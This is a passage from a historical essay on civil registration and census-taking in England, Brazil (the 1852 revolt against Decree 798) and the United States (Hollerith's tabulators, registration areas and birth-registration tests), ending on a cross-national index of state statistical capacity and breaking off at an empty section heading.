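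Parliament had tried the same fine before. According to the 1842 edition of Encyclopaedia Britannica, parents in the 1690s had five days to report a birth to the clergyman or face a penalty of forty shillings. The law accompanied a tax on births, marriages and burials, so parents who reported a birth could expect to be taxed. Clergymen who failed to keep proper records risked such heavy penalties that Parliament later excused those whose parishes had paid the tax. More than a century later, the preface to the 1811 census returns, in Vision of Britain's *Parish Register Abstract*, still ranked baptisms as the least reliable of the parish records. The comparison is loose because Victorian parents had no tax to avoid, but it shows that a fine of this size could fail.

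The registrars' fees probably did more to raise coverage at the start, because a registrar who earned a shilling for every birth he found had a reason to go door to door. But the rate stayed the same from 1837 to 1874, so it can't easily explain why coverage kept rising for decades.

Parents might also have registered a child because the entry was useful. Graham wrote in 1878 that it was so useful to the child "all through life" that a parent who neglected to obtain it was doing something criminal. But demand for certificates was modest. Higgs's article records a total of 19,639 birth, death and marriage certificates issued at Somerset House in 1875, while the registers were growing by well over a million entries a year. Local offices also sold certificates, so the full number was higher, but most parents in the 1840s and 1850s still can't have expected to need one.

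The remaining explanation is habit. It fits the slow, steady fall in Glass's estimates of unregistered births better than the other explanations do, though partly because nobody can measure it. Registrars got to know their districts, and parents learned that baptism did not count as registration. By the 1870s many parents had had their own births registered. More of them could also read a notice. In 1837 no more than 58 in every 100 people who married could sign their names, and by 1876 the figure was 81.

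Deaths are a useful comparison with births because the same men registered both, in the same districts and for the same pay. Lister estimated that about 340,500 people died in the first year of registration. His registrars recorded 338,660 of these deaths, including late entries, which would mean they missed fewer than 1 in 100. His estimate was rough because he had to guess how many burials the old parish registers had left out, but a moderate error would not make death registration as incomplete as birth registration.

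Death registration was tied to burial, which a family could not put off as it could the registration of a birth. The registrar gave the undertaker a free certificate to hand to the clergyman at the funeral. A clergyman who buried someone without one and did not report it within seven days forfeited £10. This penalty probably worked better than a fine on parents because clergymen were far fewer and easier to find. They would also notice a missing certificate at the funeral, whereas nobody was in a position to make a similar check when a child was born.

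### Scotland's faster start

Scotland is the strongest example in favour of compulsory registration. Its Registration Act of 1854 made registration compulsory from its start in 1855, and Glass judged the Scottish birth registers reasonably complete after 1861. Scotland took about six years to reach that standard, while England and Wales took about forty.

But Scotland also started eighteen years later and could learn from the English system. By 1847 a medical reviewer of the *Seventh Annual Report of the Registrar-General of Births, Deaths, and Marriages* was already complaining that Scotland and Ireland had no such system. Compulsion from the start probably helped the Scots, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference it explains.

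Both systems left out stillborn children. *Stillbirth registration and perceptions of infant death, 1900–60* quotes the *Scotsman* newspaper, which in 1855 called this "a manifest omission". A baby who lived for an hour needed both a birth and a death entry, so anyone who passed such a baby off as stillborn could avoid the registrar. To prevent this in England, the 1874 Act required a certificate or signed declaration before a stillborn child could be buried, but stillbirths did not get their own register until an Act of 1926.

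### What Farr did with the deaths

Farr could do more with the death returns than with the birth returns, because the death returns were nearly complete from the beginning and gave a cause of death. In the spring of 1837, before registration started, Lister persuaded the Royal Colleges of Physicians and of Surgeons and the Society of Apothecaries to ask doctors to write down the cause of each death for the family to show the registrar. This was voluntary until 1874, when the new Act required the doctor who had attended the patient to sign a certificate.

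Lister gave the first returns to Farr, who classified the causes of death and compared them across places. In his letter on the deaths of 1876, Farr wrote that recording the date and place of a death was not enough, and that people in England also asked, "Why did this man, this woman, this child die?"

The share of deaths that occurred in old age varied widely between places. In the first year, 145 of every 1,000 deaths in England and Wales were of people aged 70 or over. The figure was 210 in the North Riding of Yorkshire and the nearby country districts, and only 79 in Leeds. Some of this gap arose because fast-growing towns had a smaller proportion of old people. To separate the effect of age from that of health, Farr needed census figures for the number of people of each age living in a district. The office ran the census from 1841 and began publishing its results by registration district,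 so that the death and population figures covered the same areas.

From January 1840 the office also published London's deaths every week. *Patterns of smallpox mortality in London, England, over three centuries* reports that the office's returns recorded 357 smallpox deaths in 1842, while the old weekly bills, which relied on Anglican burials, recorded 34. The new returns covered a somewhat larger area, but that can hardly explain a tenfold difference.

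Friendly societies, the clubs through which working people saved for sickness and old age, needed data on age at death to set their contributions. Before national registration, they used tables based on a single town or on the customers of an insurance office. Of 1,000 people alive at 25, 343 would reach 65 according to the Northampton table and 513 according to the Carlisle table. If a society used the Northampton table but its members lived as long as the Carlisle table predicted, it would have three pensioners to support for every two it had planned for. Farr used the national registers to build life tables for the whole country.

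## Brazil's abandoned civil register, 1852 to 1889

England's register missed many births in its early years, but it kept running and its coverage gradually rose. Brazil's government suspended its own civil register on 29 January 1852, four weeks after it was due to start, because armed crowds in the northeast had risen against the register. The government also suspended the first national census, planned for that July. Brazil was then an empire of about eight million people, a quarter of them slaves. It did not hold a national census until 1872, and its civil register had little success before 1889.

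### What Decree 798 required

Brazil's Catholic priests already recorded baptisms, marriages and burials, but few sent the government any figures. In March 1850 the Viscount of Mont'Alegre, the minister responsible, complained that only the capital and four provinces had reported, and only two of the provinces in detail. He proposed making every priest send in a yearly list and withholding each priest's stipend until he did (quoted in Palacios y Olivares 2006, *Revoltas camponesas no Brasil escravista*). That would have been close to the Swedish system, but the government decided to set up its own register instead.

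On 18 June 1851, the Brazilian government issued Decree 797, which ordered a census for 15 July 1852, and Decree 798, which ordered a register of births and deaths from 1 January 1852, partly to prepare for the census. Mara Loveman's *Blinded Like a State* (2007) describes the rules for the register. The clerks of the justices of the peace (*escrivães*) were to keep it. A father had 72 hours to report a birth, compared with 42 days for parents in England, and a family had 24 hours to report a death. Slave owners had to report the children of their slaves. The clerks were to submit totals every six months, in tables with separate columns for free, indigenous and enslaved people.

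To make people comply, the decree forbade priests to baptise a child without a certificate from the clerk, unless the baby seemed likely to die. Burial in a church cemetery also required a certificate. English registrars issued burial certificates free, but in Brazil the clerk could charge for either certificate and might live several days' walk away. Some clerks in the province of Rio de Janeiro also illegally charged 240 or 600 réis to record a death. Loveman puts such sums at about one or two days' wages for a rural labourer in Pernambuco, the province where the revolt was largest.

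When January came, many clerks had not received the official forms, so nobody in their districts could obey the law. The government hurriedly told priests in those places to carry on baptising and burying as before.

### "The paper of slavery"

Saavedra, in *Recenseamento e conflito no Brasil Imperial* (2015), traces the first protests to the province of Alagoas in November 1851, before the register began. In December, armed men in Pernambuco tore down notices of the decree and threatened to kill anyone who read it aloud. People later called the revolt the War of the Wasps because, according to Saavedra, the approaching crowds sounded like a swarm.

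On 1 January 1852 men, women and children surrounded the church at Pau d'Alho, a farming town in Pernambuco's sugar region. In *O Ronco da Abelha*, Oliveira (2005) puts their number at about a thousand at first and perhaps four thousand by the end. Historians know so little about their leader, João dos Remédios, that Oliveira wonders whether he was a healer or a herbalist. The local authorities left town. The next day some of the rebels, calling themselves "poor blacks and mulattos", asked the acting police chief whether the news about "the paper of slavery" was true.

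Loveman found reports of disturbances in at least 31 localities, with crowds ranging from one hundred to several thousand. The provincial president sent an infantry battalion of roughly a hundred men to Pau d'Alho. Rebels ambushed it in the woods, killing two soldiers and wounding five. A Capuchin missionary, Frei Caetano de Messina, then persuaded the townspeople to put down their weapons and the commander to wait before marching in. As the unrest spread, the president sent an artillery battalion and called up nearly a thousand national guardsmen.

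Palacios y Olivares counts 12 dead and 15 wounded in the revolt, but notes that some of the violence came from people using it as cover to settle private scores. Saavedra quotes a later estimate by Oliveira of about ten deaths. Both figures are low for a revolt that spread across five provinces, and the rebels mostly targeted the decree itself, tearing up notices, carrying off books and preventing priests from reading the text at Mass.

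The rumour that the decree would enslave free people of colour was false, and the clerks were not even supposed to record a free person's colour. But Brazil had closed its ports to the African slave trade in 1850, and poor people in the northeast could see that planters might soon look for labour elsewhere. Oliveira quotes a story circulating at the time that the south wanted to enslave the children of the north.

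The new registers made this fear worse because priests had kept separate volumes for free and enslaved people, whereas the clerks would enter both in the same one. According to *O surgimento do conceito de estatística no contexto do primeiro recenseamento* (Carvalho and Alfonso-Goldfarb, 2025), people were afraid of losing the parish record that showed they were free. The decree did not abolish the parish registers, but people who could not read and had heard that the clerk now decided on baptisms had no easy way of knowing that. One official complained that rebels were visiting the workers on his family's plantations and telling parents that he would have his godchildren entered as his slaves.

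Illegal enslavement did happen. Judy Bieber Freitas, cited by Oliveira, found more than fifty complaints of it from the backlands of Minas Gerais between 1850 and 1860, and Loveman adds that local officials were sometimes involved. Poor men also had reason to fear the army, which took recruits by force, often on the word of a local official with a grudge.

Supporters of the decree argued that a register would protect free people by giving them proof of their status. After 1871, a compulsory register of slaves did make illegal sales harder, because anyone claiming to own a person had to prove it. But the 1852 decree put local officials in charge of the register, the kind of men the poor had most reason to distrust.

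The rebels' other grievance concerned baptism, which they believed a child needed to enter heaven. One priest reported that his parishioners would rather let their children die as pagans than give their names at the clerk's house.

### Explanations for the revolt

Pernambuco's ruling Conservatives blamed the revolt on the Liberals, whose own armed uprising in the province, the Praieira, they had defeated in 1849. The historian Hamilton de Mattos Monteiro later took a similar view, but also suspected churchmen. There is little evidence for this view. Liberal leaders condemned the rebels, some of them offered to help suppress the revolt, and the provincial president, who was not a Liberal, cleared their party in his report for 1852.

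The Church had a clearer motive. In December 1851 the Archbishop of Bahia had asked the emperor to reconsider and suggested that priests would keep the registers better than the clerks. When the government abandoned the decree, the priests kept their monopoly, with its fees and state subsidy. Yet the Bishop of Pernambuco ordered his clergy to defend the decree, and several priests wrote that crowds had threatened their lives. Loveman found no evidence that priests incited the revolt, though she can't rule it out. A plot would explain who started the rumour, but not why thousands of people believed it.

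Palacios y Olivares gives an economic explanation for the revolt. He sees the decree as one of several measures the state was taking in preparation for turning independent small farmers into plantation labourers, and thinks the farmers understood this. He even calls the revolt partly a defence of slavery, because the free poor were safe from plantation labour only as long as there were slaves to do it.

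Loveman accepts that the end of the slave trade made people uneasy, but doubts the rest. Slavery lasted until 1888, and the northeastern plantations still had plenty of slaves in the 1850s. Resisting one's own enslavement also doesn't imply support for enslaving others. Oliveira's figures suggest a more immediate economic cause. Between 1830 and 1847, cotton fell from 34 to 9 per cent of Pernambuco's foreign trade while sugar rose from 59 to 84 per cent, and many small cotton growers lost their land. These pressures help explain the tension in the region, but not why the crowds targeted a birth register.

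Loveman's own explanation is that the government believed it had far more authority and power in the countryside than it did. Her title plays on Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, but she thinks the rulers' lack of interest in how rural people lived was a worse problem than their lack of censuses and standard names, because it left them unable to foresee how the decree would look to those people. They assumed everyone would recognise the state's right to record a birth, and when people resisted, officials put it down to ignorance.

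At least one senior politician, the Viscount of Olinda, saw the danger. In January 1852, while the Council of State was making minor changes to the decree, he argued for revoking it and giving the registers to the parish priests. He said it was wise to respect popular prejudices in such matters. The council outvoted him, but the government suspended the decree a week later.

Loveman's account fits the events of January 1852 better than rival accounts do, because it explains what was wrong with this particular decree. Her view that priests could have made registration easier is less convincing. People certainly trusted the priests more than the clerks, but Mont'Alegre had turned against the priests because most of them sent in no figures. A register kept by priests might have avoided a revolt and still left the government with very little data.

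The government also gave in quickly because it could do without the figures. Oliveira points out that, so soon after the Praieira, it valued order in Pernambuco more than a register that was useful but not urgent. Some slave owners may have been glad to see the census go, because a count could have exposed people they had bought illegally since Brazil first banned the import of slaves in 1831. However, Oliveira found no sign that anyone outside the northeast asked for the suspension.

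### A census, an office and still no register

Decree 907, in the published laws of the Imperio do Brasil, suspended both the register and the census until further notice. The census was already in difficulty for reasons that did not involve the rebels. On 4 January the government had extended the deadlines for delivering and collecting the forms, after the president of Minas Gerais warned that some parishes were too large and too remote for the original timetable.

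The government took up the census again in 1870, when the minister asked for unlimited funds to hold one on 31 December. José de Alencar, a novelist and member of parliament, replied that this was physically impossible in a country where some provinces were more than thirty days' travel from the capital, and that false statistics were worse than none. He also urged the government to leave registration to the priests to avoid provoking another revolt.

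A law of September 1870 created a statistical office, the Directoria Geral de Estatística, which opened in January 1871 and had nineteen months to prepare for the census of 1 August 1872. The law also required the government to organise a register of births, marriages and deaths, according to the text republished by IBGE, Brazil's present statistical office. Camargo notes in *O censo de 1872 e a utopia estatística do Brasil Imperial* that the new office was to compile yearly tables of these events.

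A decree of April 1874 then established the register. According to Loveman, the government had learned from 1852. It put parish priests in charge of the books and scheduled the start for two years after the census, not six months before it as it had then. This time nobody rebelled, and Brazil now had a statistical office, a completed census and registrars whom people trusted.

The register still failed. Parliament had to pass another registration law in 1887, and a further decree followed in 1888. Loveman dates the first real progress to the republic, which replaced the empire in 1889. Even in the 1940s, a proposal to the president for reforming civil registration described the state of the country's vital statistics as pitiful.

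This later history complicates Loveman's argument, which she builds mainly on 1852. The 1874 decree removed what had most offended people but still did not produce a working register. She discusses the decree only in a footnote, so the reasons it failed are uncertain, though distance, poverty and a shortage of officials are likely ones. A state can apparently win people's acceptance of a register and still be unable to run one. It also seems to need more than a census and a statistical office to make a register work, since Brazil had both by 1872.

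### Revolt and quiet refusal

Loveman searched widely for published accounts of other popular revolts against the introduction of civil registration and found none. She acknowledges that she may have missed some, because historians have written little about registration and some of that work is hard to find. England had a riot, but no resistance there forced the government to retreat. Elsewhere, people who disliked registration usually avoided it. In northern Bulgaria under Ottoman rule, for example, priests and peasants evaded birth registers because they believed registering a baby invited illness and death.

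Censuses have provoked open protest more often than civil registration has. Opponents of the British bill of 1753 predicted resistance, and in 1844 former slaves on the Caribbean island of Dominica rose against a census that they feared would return them to slavery. Loveman's explanation is that a census reaches a whole district at about the same time, so neighbours face it together. Births happen one at a time, and each family can decide whether to report one.

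Decree 798 was an exception partly because it had a single starting date and officials announced it with notices on church doors and public readings, so whole congregations heard about it together. It also made quiet refusal riskier, because a mother who ignored the clerk risked having the priest refuse to baptize her child. In England in 1838, a mother could have her baby christened while she waited for the registrar to call.

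The revolt at least made the problem obvious to the government within weeks. Quiet refusal is much harder to detect, because a register has few entries whether parents are avoiding it, clerks are neglecting it or few children are being born. An independent count can help distinguish these causes, but when Brazil cancelled its census in 1852, it gave up the chance of a national count for twenty years.

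## The United States, 1880 to 1933: machine tabulation and tested registration

Unlike Brazil, the United States held its censuses on schedule, every ten years from 1790. By 1880, however, tabulation had become a problem, and clerks in Washington took until 1887 to finish that year's returns. The Constitution left the registration of births and deaths to the states, many of which did it badly or not at all, so federal officials had to work out which states' figures they could trust.

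### Seven years of tally marks

Clerks for the 1880 census read through the enumerators' sheets, made a tally mark for each person in one of many small squares, then counted the marks and added up the totals. Herman Hollerith, an engineer who had worked on that census, recalled in his 1889 article *An Electric Tabulating System* that people at the time called the method "barbarous".

The delay came partly from the country's growth to about 50 million people and partly from the office's demand for far more detail. The office had sorted people into 14 age groups in 1860 and 25 in 1870, but in 1880 it tallied every year of age, more than 100 in all. It then divided each age by sex and into native white, foreign white and "colored", which made over 600 squares for one set of figures. Every new combination meant going through the sheets again. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Tabulation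 and Processing*, the chief clerk, Charles Seaton, had invented a device that brought several tally sheets close together, but it could not keep up with the number of returns.

The Washington office cost $2.39 million, more than the $2.10 million paid to the enumerators, yet it left some answers unused. Enumerators had asked about marital status, for example, but nobody compiled the replies, which Hollerith attributed to lack of funds. Francis Walker, who ran the 1880 census, told him that a statistician can seldom do less than his predecessors and usually wants to do more, so the tables get steadily more complicated.

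In 1885, Massachusetts had tried writing each person's details on a separate card, so that clerks could sort the cards into piles and count them. Its two million cards weighed about 14 tons. Hollerith worked out that the next national census would need 450 tons of cards, and that misplacing a few would cause almost endless confusion.

### Hollerith's cards

Hollerith kept the separate card but put the answers in a form that a machine could read. His card measured 3 by 5½ inches, and a hole in a particular quarter-inch square stood for a particular answer. His article describes the work in this order:

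1. District. A clerk punched the code for the enumeration district through five or six cards at once, since everyone in the district shared it. A wire pushed through the holes in a stack would later catch on any card from another district.
2. Person. A clerk copied one person's answers on to a card with a keyboard punch, pressing a pin into a lettered plate for each answer. Age took two holes, one for the tens and one for the units.
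3. Reading. The operator laid the card on a rubber plate, which had a small cup of mercury under each square, and pulled down a box of spring-loaded pins. The card pushed most of the pins back. Wherever it had a hole, a pin passed through into the mercury and closed an electric circuit.
4. Counting. Each circuit moved the hand of a dial forward by one. With relays, which are switches worked by other circuits, one dial could count a combination such as native white men. When the last card of the district had gone through, the dials showed the district's totals.
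5. Sorting. A circuit also opened the lid of one compartment in a box beside the machine. The operator dropped the card in, ready for the next table.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *The Hollerith Machine* says the operator wrote down the dial readings and reset the dials after every card. Hollerith's own account is more believable, because doing this for each card would have wasted most of the machine's speed.

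In 1888 the Census Office tested three systems, including Hollerith's, on returns from four areas of St Louis. Hollerith took 72.5 hours to transfer the data to cards, and his rivals took 100.5 and 144.5 hours for the equivalent step. He then prepared the data for tabulation in 5.5 hours, while they took 55.5 and 44.5. His machine was at least eight times as fast at this second stage, but transferring the data to cards took 93 per cent of his total time.

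Copying records onto cards was still the slow part in 1890. A clerk could punch about 500 cards a day, which an experienced operator could put through the tabulator in a little over six minutes, at 80 cards a minute. At 500 cards a day, punching cards for 63 million people required about 126,000 working days. WETA's *The First Electric Census, Brought to You by the Hollerith Tabulator* (2024) adds that operators fed every card by hand twice.

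The office finished publishing the 1890 results 18 months sooner than the 1880 results, although it had collected more data, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. The gain was much smaller than the St Louis test might suggest, presumably because people still had to punch the cards and prepare 25 volumes for the printer.

Accuracy may have mattered as much as speed. A wrongly punched card put a total out by one, whereas a single slip with tally marks could put it out by hundreds or thousands. The Swedish clergy's figures had gone through four rounds of addition by hand, which introduced errors. Hollerith called errors in counting "practically impossible", but he had a commercial interest in saying so. No machine could correct an age that the enumerator had written down wrongly.

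### A permanent office

Congress treated every census as a separate job and let the Census Office close after each count. Robert C. Davis, in a history of census confidentiality, traces this to the bill of 1790, which provided for a cheap, one-off operation by officials who already had other work. Each later census needed its own Act and a new staff.

As a result, Davis argues, the federal government could not build expertise. In 1840 the official checking the returns reported more than 20,000 errors in those from Massachusetts alone. Joseph Kennedy, who ran the 1850 census, was a lawyer and journalist with good party connections, and he soon had to ask two statisticians for advice. By the 1880s closing the office can't have saved much money either, because the clerks finished tabulating one census in 1887 and Congress had ordered the next by the spring of 1889.

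In December 1901 President Theodore Roosevelt asked Congress for a permanent census bureau, promising "better, cheaper, and more satisfactory work". The Census Office became permanent on 6 March 1902, according to a U.S. Census Bureau timeline. It could then employ specialists between censuses and work on projects that took longer than one count.

One such project was the Bureau's own tabulating machine. Hollerith received his patent in January 1889, and the census office rented his machines for the 1890 and 1900 censuses. For 1900 he raised the rent to a level that the Bureau's history calls "intolerably high". An office that had to start counting within months could hardly design a replacement, but after 1902 the Bureau had eight years before the next census. Its staff, led by James Powers, built a machine with an automatic feeder and a card sorter, and the Bureau used its own machines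 for the 1910 census.

The Bureau was still not fully independent after building its own machines. Powers held the patent on his design, and in 1911 he left to found a tabulating company. Hollerith's firm merged with three others that year and later became IBM.

### From posted lists to confidential returns

The assistant marshals kept posting their lists in public through the census of 1840. Davis thinks few people objected because the lists contained little that the neighbours did not already know, though he doubts that posting them improved accuracy much.

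Businesses were the first to want secrecy. Few manufacturers answered the 1820 census, amid fears that competitors would learn from the figures, so Congress dropped the manufacturing questions in 1830. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Protections Evolve Continuously to Address Emerging Threats* (2020), officials in 1840 assured firms that their information would be safe. Several counties in the South still refused to answer the economic questions, and former president Andrew Jackson was convinced that "the foolish questions" had cost his party Tennessee.

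The census of 1850 listed every free person by name and asked who was insane, a pauper or a convict. Posting such lists would have been a different matter, and Congress dropped the requirement. Yet some assistant marshals passed on what they had learned, out of curiosity or for profit, and the government had to order them to stop. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Confidentiality and Privacy* shows how slowly the law caught up:

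- 1880: enumerators swore an oath of secrecy and faced a $500 fine for disclosing facts about property or business.
- 1890: the ban covered any information, but local officials could buy lists of names, with age, sex, birthplace and race, at 25 cents per 100 names.
- 1910: the maximum penalty rose to a $1,000 fine and two years in prison.
- 1919: unauthorised disclosure of personal data became a felony.

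President William Taft promised in 1910 that the census had nothing to do with "army or jury service" and that nobody could be harmed by answering. But during the First World War, the Census Bureau gave transcripts of individual records to the Justice Department and local draft boards, often for cases against men arrested for evading the draft. A government lawyer held in 1917 that the Bureau's director could hand over names and ages at his discretion. The 1919 Act forbade the director to disclose business records but still left him that discretion over personal ones.

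The prison terms were therefore aimed at clerks who gossiped, but the person with the most power to break Taft's promise could do so legally. The Bureau began to interpret confidentiality much more strictly only shortly before the 1930 census. Businesses had stronger protection, but Anderson and Seltzer found that other departments, regulators, courts and members of Congress repeatedly contested it, with mixed results.

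### Registration areas

Some people requested transcripts of their own census records. Civil War veterans used them to prove their ages for pensions, and in 1917 young men used them to find out whether they had to register for the draft. Many of these men had no birth certificate.

From 1850 federal census enumerators asked each household who had died in the past year, but the answers were too incomplete to be much use as national figures on deaths. By the end of the century officials wanted continuous figures. Gay (1994), in *Improving the Completeness and Accuracy of the Vital Registration and Vital Statistics*, explains that they chose to work through the states instead of seeking a change to the Constitution.

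The registration area was a group of states whose figures the Bureau accepted for the national statistics. To join, a state had to make registration compulsory, record certain items on its certificates and register at least 90 per cent of births or deaths. The Bureau had no power to order states to meet these conditions, so it could only leave those that did not out of the tables.

The registration area for deaths began in 1880 with Massachusetts, New Jersey, Washington, D.C., and several large cities. In 1900 officials made it a national system, with ten states and Washington. Deaths came before births because health officials found death records more useful for fighting disease and because, as in England, a family usually needed a permit to bury someone. The statistician Sharon Lohr writes in *Vital Statistics During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* that only 33 states were in the area during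 the pandemic. The national statistics therefore left out about a quarter of the population that year.

States also had to record the same information, but in 1900 hardly any two places used identical birth and death certificates. Our Data Ourselves' *Birth Certificate Standardization* describes how the Bureau and the American Public Health Association designed a standard birth certificate in 1903, making it 6 by 8 inches so that clerks could immediately tell it from a death certificate. A model state law followed in 1907. Under this system, local registrars sent the original certificates every month to a state registrar, who issued the forms and the rules.

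CDC's *Registration area* dates the birth registration area to 1915, again with ten states and Washington, D.C. By 1919 the area covered 20 states and a little over half of the country's people. Most of the South joined late, and Texas completed both the birth and death registration areas when it joined in 1933.

### Birth-registration tests

In 1913 the Children's Bureau, a federal agency under Julia Lathrop, began sending women volunteers from house to house in selected neighbourhoods to ask about recent births. The Bureau then compared their lists with the official records.

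The Children's Bureau's *An Outline for a Birth-Registration Test* (1919) told local committees how to test whether births were being registered. They should first find out what the law required and who had to report a birth, then visit the registrar and assure him that the test was no criticism of his work. Canvassers would call at every house on a set day or during a set week and fill in a card for each baby born in the past twelve months, including those who had died. Two or three careful workers would then look for each baby in the register. The cards recorded the parents' race and birthplace and who had attended the birth, so the committee could see which kinds of births were missing from the register.

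The early results were poor. In one town, mothers said that 192 children were registered and 123 were not, and they did not know about another 301. In another town, the authorities had reports of only 17 of 95 births. In one southern county, 76.8 per cent of the white babies examined were registered, but only 38.4 per cent of the black babies were.

The Children's Bureau also found gaps in places that the Census Bureau had already admitted to the registration area. In one city it studied, more than half of the unregistered babies had Lithuanian mothers, who lived in an isolated part of town. A registrar could miss one neighbourhood and still have a respectable total for the city.

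### The two-list method

A canvass can be used to check a register even if the canvassers miss many births. Suppose a register has 900 births and a canvass finds 500, 450 of which are also in the register. The register's coverage is then 450 ÷ 500, or 90 per cent, and the estimated total is 900 × 500 ÷ 450 = 1,000 births.

| | Found by the canvass | Missed by the canvass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
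| Registered | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Unregistered | 50 | 50 (estimated) | 100 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Neither list includes the 50 births marked as estimated. *On a Method of Estimating Birth and Death Rates* (Chandrasekaran and Deming, 1949) was published too late for the early tests. Before then, officials calculated only the share of known births that were on the register.

Even that share is too high when both lists tend to miss the same families. Suppose a town has 800 births in families who speak English and 200 in families who do not. The registrar records 720 of the first group and 80 of the second, so true coverage is 80 per cent. Canvassers find 600 births in the first group, of which 540 are on the register, and 50 in the second, of which 20 are. The register therefore has 560 of the canvassers' 650 births, which suggests coverage of 86 per cent and a total of about 929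 births.

Calculating the births in each group separately corrects this. The result is 720 × 600 ÷ 540 = 800 births for the first group and 80 × 50 ÷ 20 = 200 for the second. The correction works only if the clerks know which groups to separate and both lists include some births from each. If neither the registrar nor the canvassers enter the Lithuanian quarter, the calculation leaves out its births.

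Matching errors also distort the estimate. If clerks overlook 50 of the 450 matches in the first example because of misspelt names, coverage appears to be 80 per cent and the estimated total rises to 1,125. Loose matching pairs records of different births, which makes coverage look too high and the estimated total too low. Iwao Moriyama, in *Measurement of Birth and Death Registration Completeness*, recommends also checking the parents' names and ages and the place of birth, and going back to the household when a match is in doubt.

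Moriyama also warns that a survey must not encourage people to register, and he would keep its purpose secret even from the interviewers. The Children's Bureau instead recommended posters, speeches in churches and theatres, and a "Birth-Registration Week". It wanted to raise coverage as well as measure it, which was reasonable for a child-welfare agency. But if the publicity prompted mothers to register births, the survey would overstate how complete the register had been before the campaign.

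### Admitted states that fell short

The tests for entry to the registration areas were worse than the Children's Bureau's canvasses. The Census Bureau collected names from postmasters, clergymen, newspapers and death records, and checked whether the state had registered them. Births reported in newspapers tended to be to richer, better-educated and urban families, who were also more likely to register a child. Lohr points out that state registrars then began using the same postmasters and clergymen to find events missing from the registers. This improved the registers but made the lists useless as a check on them. Deacon reported in 1937 that one postmaster's names were all on the register because he had got them from the local registrar.

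In the mid-1920s the Bureau switched to mailing households cards that asked about births and deaths in the past year. Households that had not registered a birth were less likely to return the card. Officials in Georgia and Maryland compared the cards with a house-to-house canvass in 1934 and found that the cards overstated registration coverage.

The Bureau rarely enforced its standard once a state had passed the test. It retested Michigan once in 16 years. It expelled only two states from the birth area, Rhode Island in 1919 and South Carolina in 1925, and readmitted both within three years, although it had evidence that others were well below 90 per cent. By the mid-1930s it used retests only to help states with weak registration improve. Expelling a state would have left a gap in the national figures and removed one of the few reasons the state had to co-operate.

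The 1940 census provided the first good national test of birth registration. Enumerators filled in a special card for every baby born in the previous four months, and clerks searched for a birth certificate for each card and for each infant who had died. They found certificates for 92.5 per cent. The figure was 99.4 per cent in Connecticut but only 77.6 per cent in South Carolina, although the last state had supposedly reached 90 per cent seven years earlier. Nationally, it was 94 per cent for white babies and 82 per cent for black babies. Some states used birth certificates to enforce racial law, so black parents may have had less reason to welcome them.

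These gaps distorted the health statistics. Infant mortality is infant deaths divided by births, so a state that registered most deaths but missed many births appeared to have a higher rate than it did. The published figures put black infant mortality in 1915 at 18.1 per cent. A later reconstruction from census records gives 12.6 per cent, partly because it adds missing births and partly because it includes southern states that had not yet joined the registration area.

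By 1950 the share of births registered had risen to 97.8 per cent. More women were giving birth in hospital, where 98.5 per cent of births had been registered even in 1940, compared with 86.1 per cent elsewhere. Parents also increasingly needed proof of a child's age for school and government benefits. Gay adds that American law puts the duty to report on the hospital, doctor or midwife, whereas the English Act of 1874 had put it first on the parents. A state has far fewer hospitals and midwives to instruct than parents, and it can threaten their licences if they do not report.

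## Why some states built information capacity before others

The United States took censuses for 112 years before it had a permanent office to run them, while Brazil opened its office nineteen months before its first national census. Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues compared 85 states to find out which sequence was usual and why some states started a century before others, which a few national histories can't show.

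### An index of three institutions, then of five

The 2016 working paper covers states that had more than 250,000 people, were independent before 1900 and correspond to a state that exists today. Brambor and colleagues also included some exceptions, such as Norway and British India, but the sample leaves out most of Africa south of the Sahara.

For each state and year, they recorded whether it had a census, a statistical office and a yearbook. They combined these records using item response theory, a method for scoring tests that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each pupil together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the states are the pupils and the institutions are the questions. Giving one point for each institution would have counted a yearbook the same as a census, even if the yearbook was much harder to produce.

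In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the probability that state i has institution j is:

pⱼ(θᵢ) = e^(θᵢ − βⱼ) / (1 + e^(θᵢ − βⱼ))

The symbol θᵢ stands for the state's information capacity, which nobody can observe directly, and βⱼ for the difficulty of the institution. The probability depends only on the difference between them. It is one half when they are equal and approaches 1 as capacity rises further above difficulty.

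For 1750 to 1970, the estimated difficulty was 0.37 for the office, 0.42 for the census and 0.86 for the yearbook, on a scale where 0 is average capacity. The fitted model multiplies the gap between a state's capacity and each difficulty by 3.42, which makes the probability of having each one rise more steeply with capacity. A state with a capacity of 0.5 therefore had a 57 per cent chance of having a census but only a 23 per cent chance of having a yearbook. The yearbook was clearly the hardest of the three, but the estimates for the office and the census are too close to rank.

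A second model gives each institution its own multiplier and fits the data significantly better. The office has the largest multiplier, so it separates high-capacity states from low-capacity ones most sharply. Brambor and colleagues used this model to score countries, and Sweden, Austria, France, Germany and the United Kingdom reached high scores relatively early in the nineteenth century.

Both models assume that, among states of equal capacity, those with one institution are no more likely to have another. The working paper treats this assumption as unproblematic, but governments sometimes founded a statistical office to take a census, as Brazil did. In such cases the models count a single decision twice when estimating the state's capacity.

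The five-part index in the 2020 article starts in 1789 and also grades the census. According to STANCE's codebook, a census drawn from a population register earns 30 points, a modern census 20 and an older kind 10. A state loses one point a year after going ten years without another census. A state that took its only modern census in 1850 would keep its 20 points until 1860 and have none left by 1880.

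An office, by contrast, counts permanently once a state has founded it, so France gets credit for the years from 1812 to 1833, when it had none. The rule for civil registers is even odder. Parish registers count if an official state church kept them, as in Sweden, but Catholic parish registers do not, even in Brazil, where the government paid priests a stipend. The data for Britain start in 1750 because it had a census or a civil register before 1789. It had no census then, so its Anglican parish registers presumably counted as a civil register. If so, the index shows no improvement in 1837, when England began a register meant to cover everyone.

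Brambor and colleagues tried to measure quality as well. For an appendix to the 2016 paper, they checked 113 yearbooks from 16 countries for 18 kinds of figure, including births, homicides and the length of the roads. Most yearbooks had most of them. The figures most often missing were the number of people working for the central government and the breakdown by ministry. But Britain scored very low, which they attributed to parochial tastes in what belonged in a yearbook. They presented the measure only as work in progress.

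### The order of adoption

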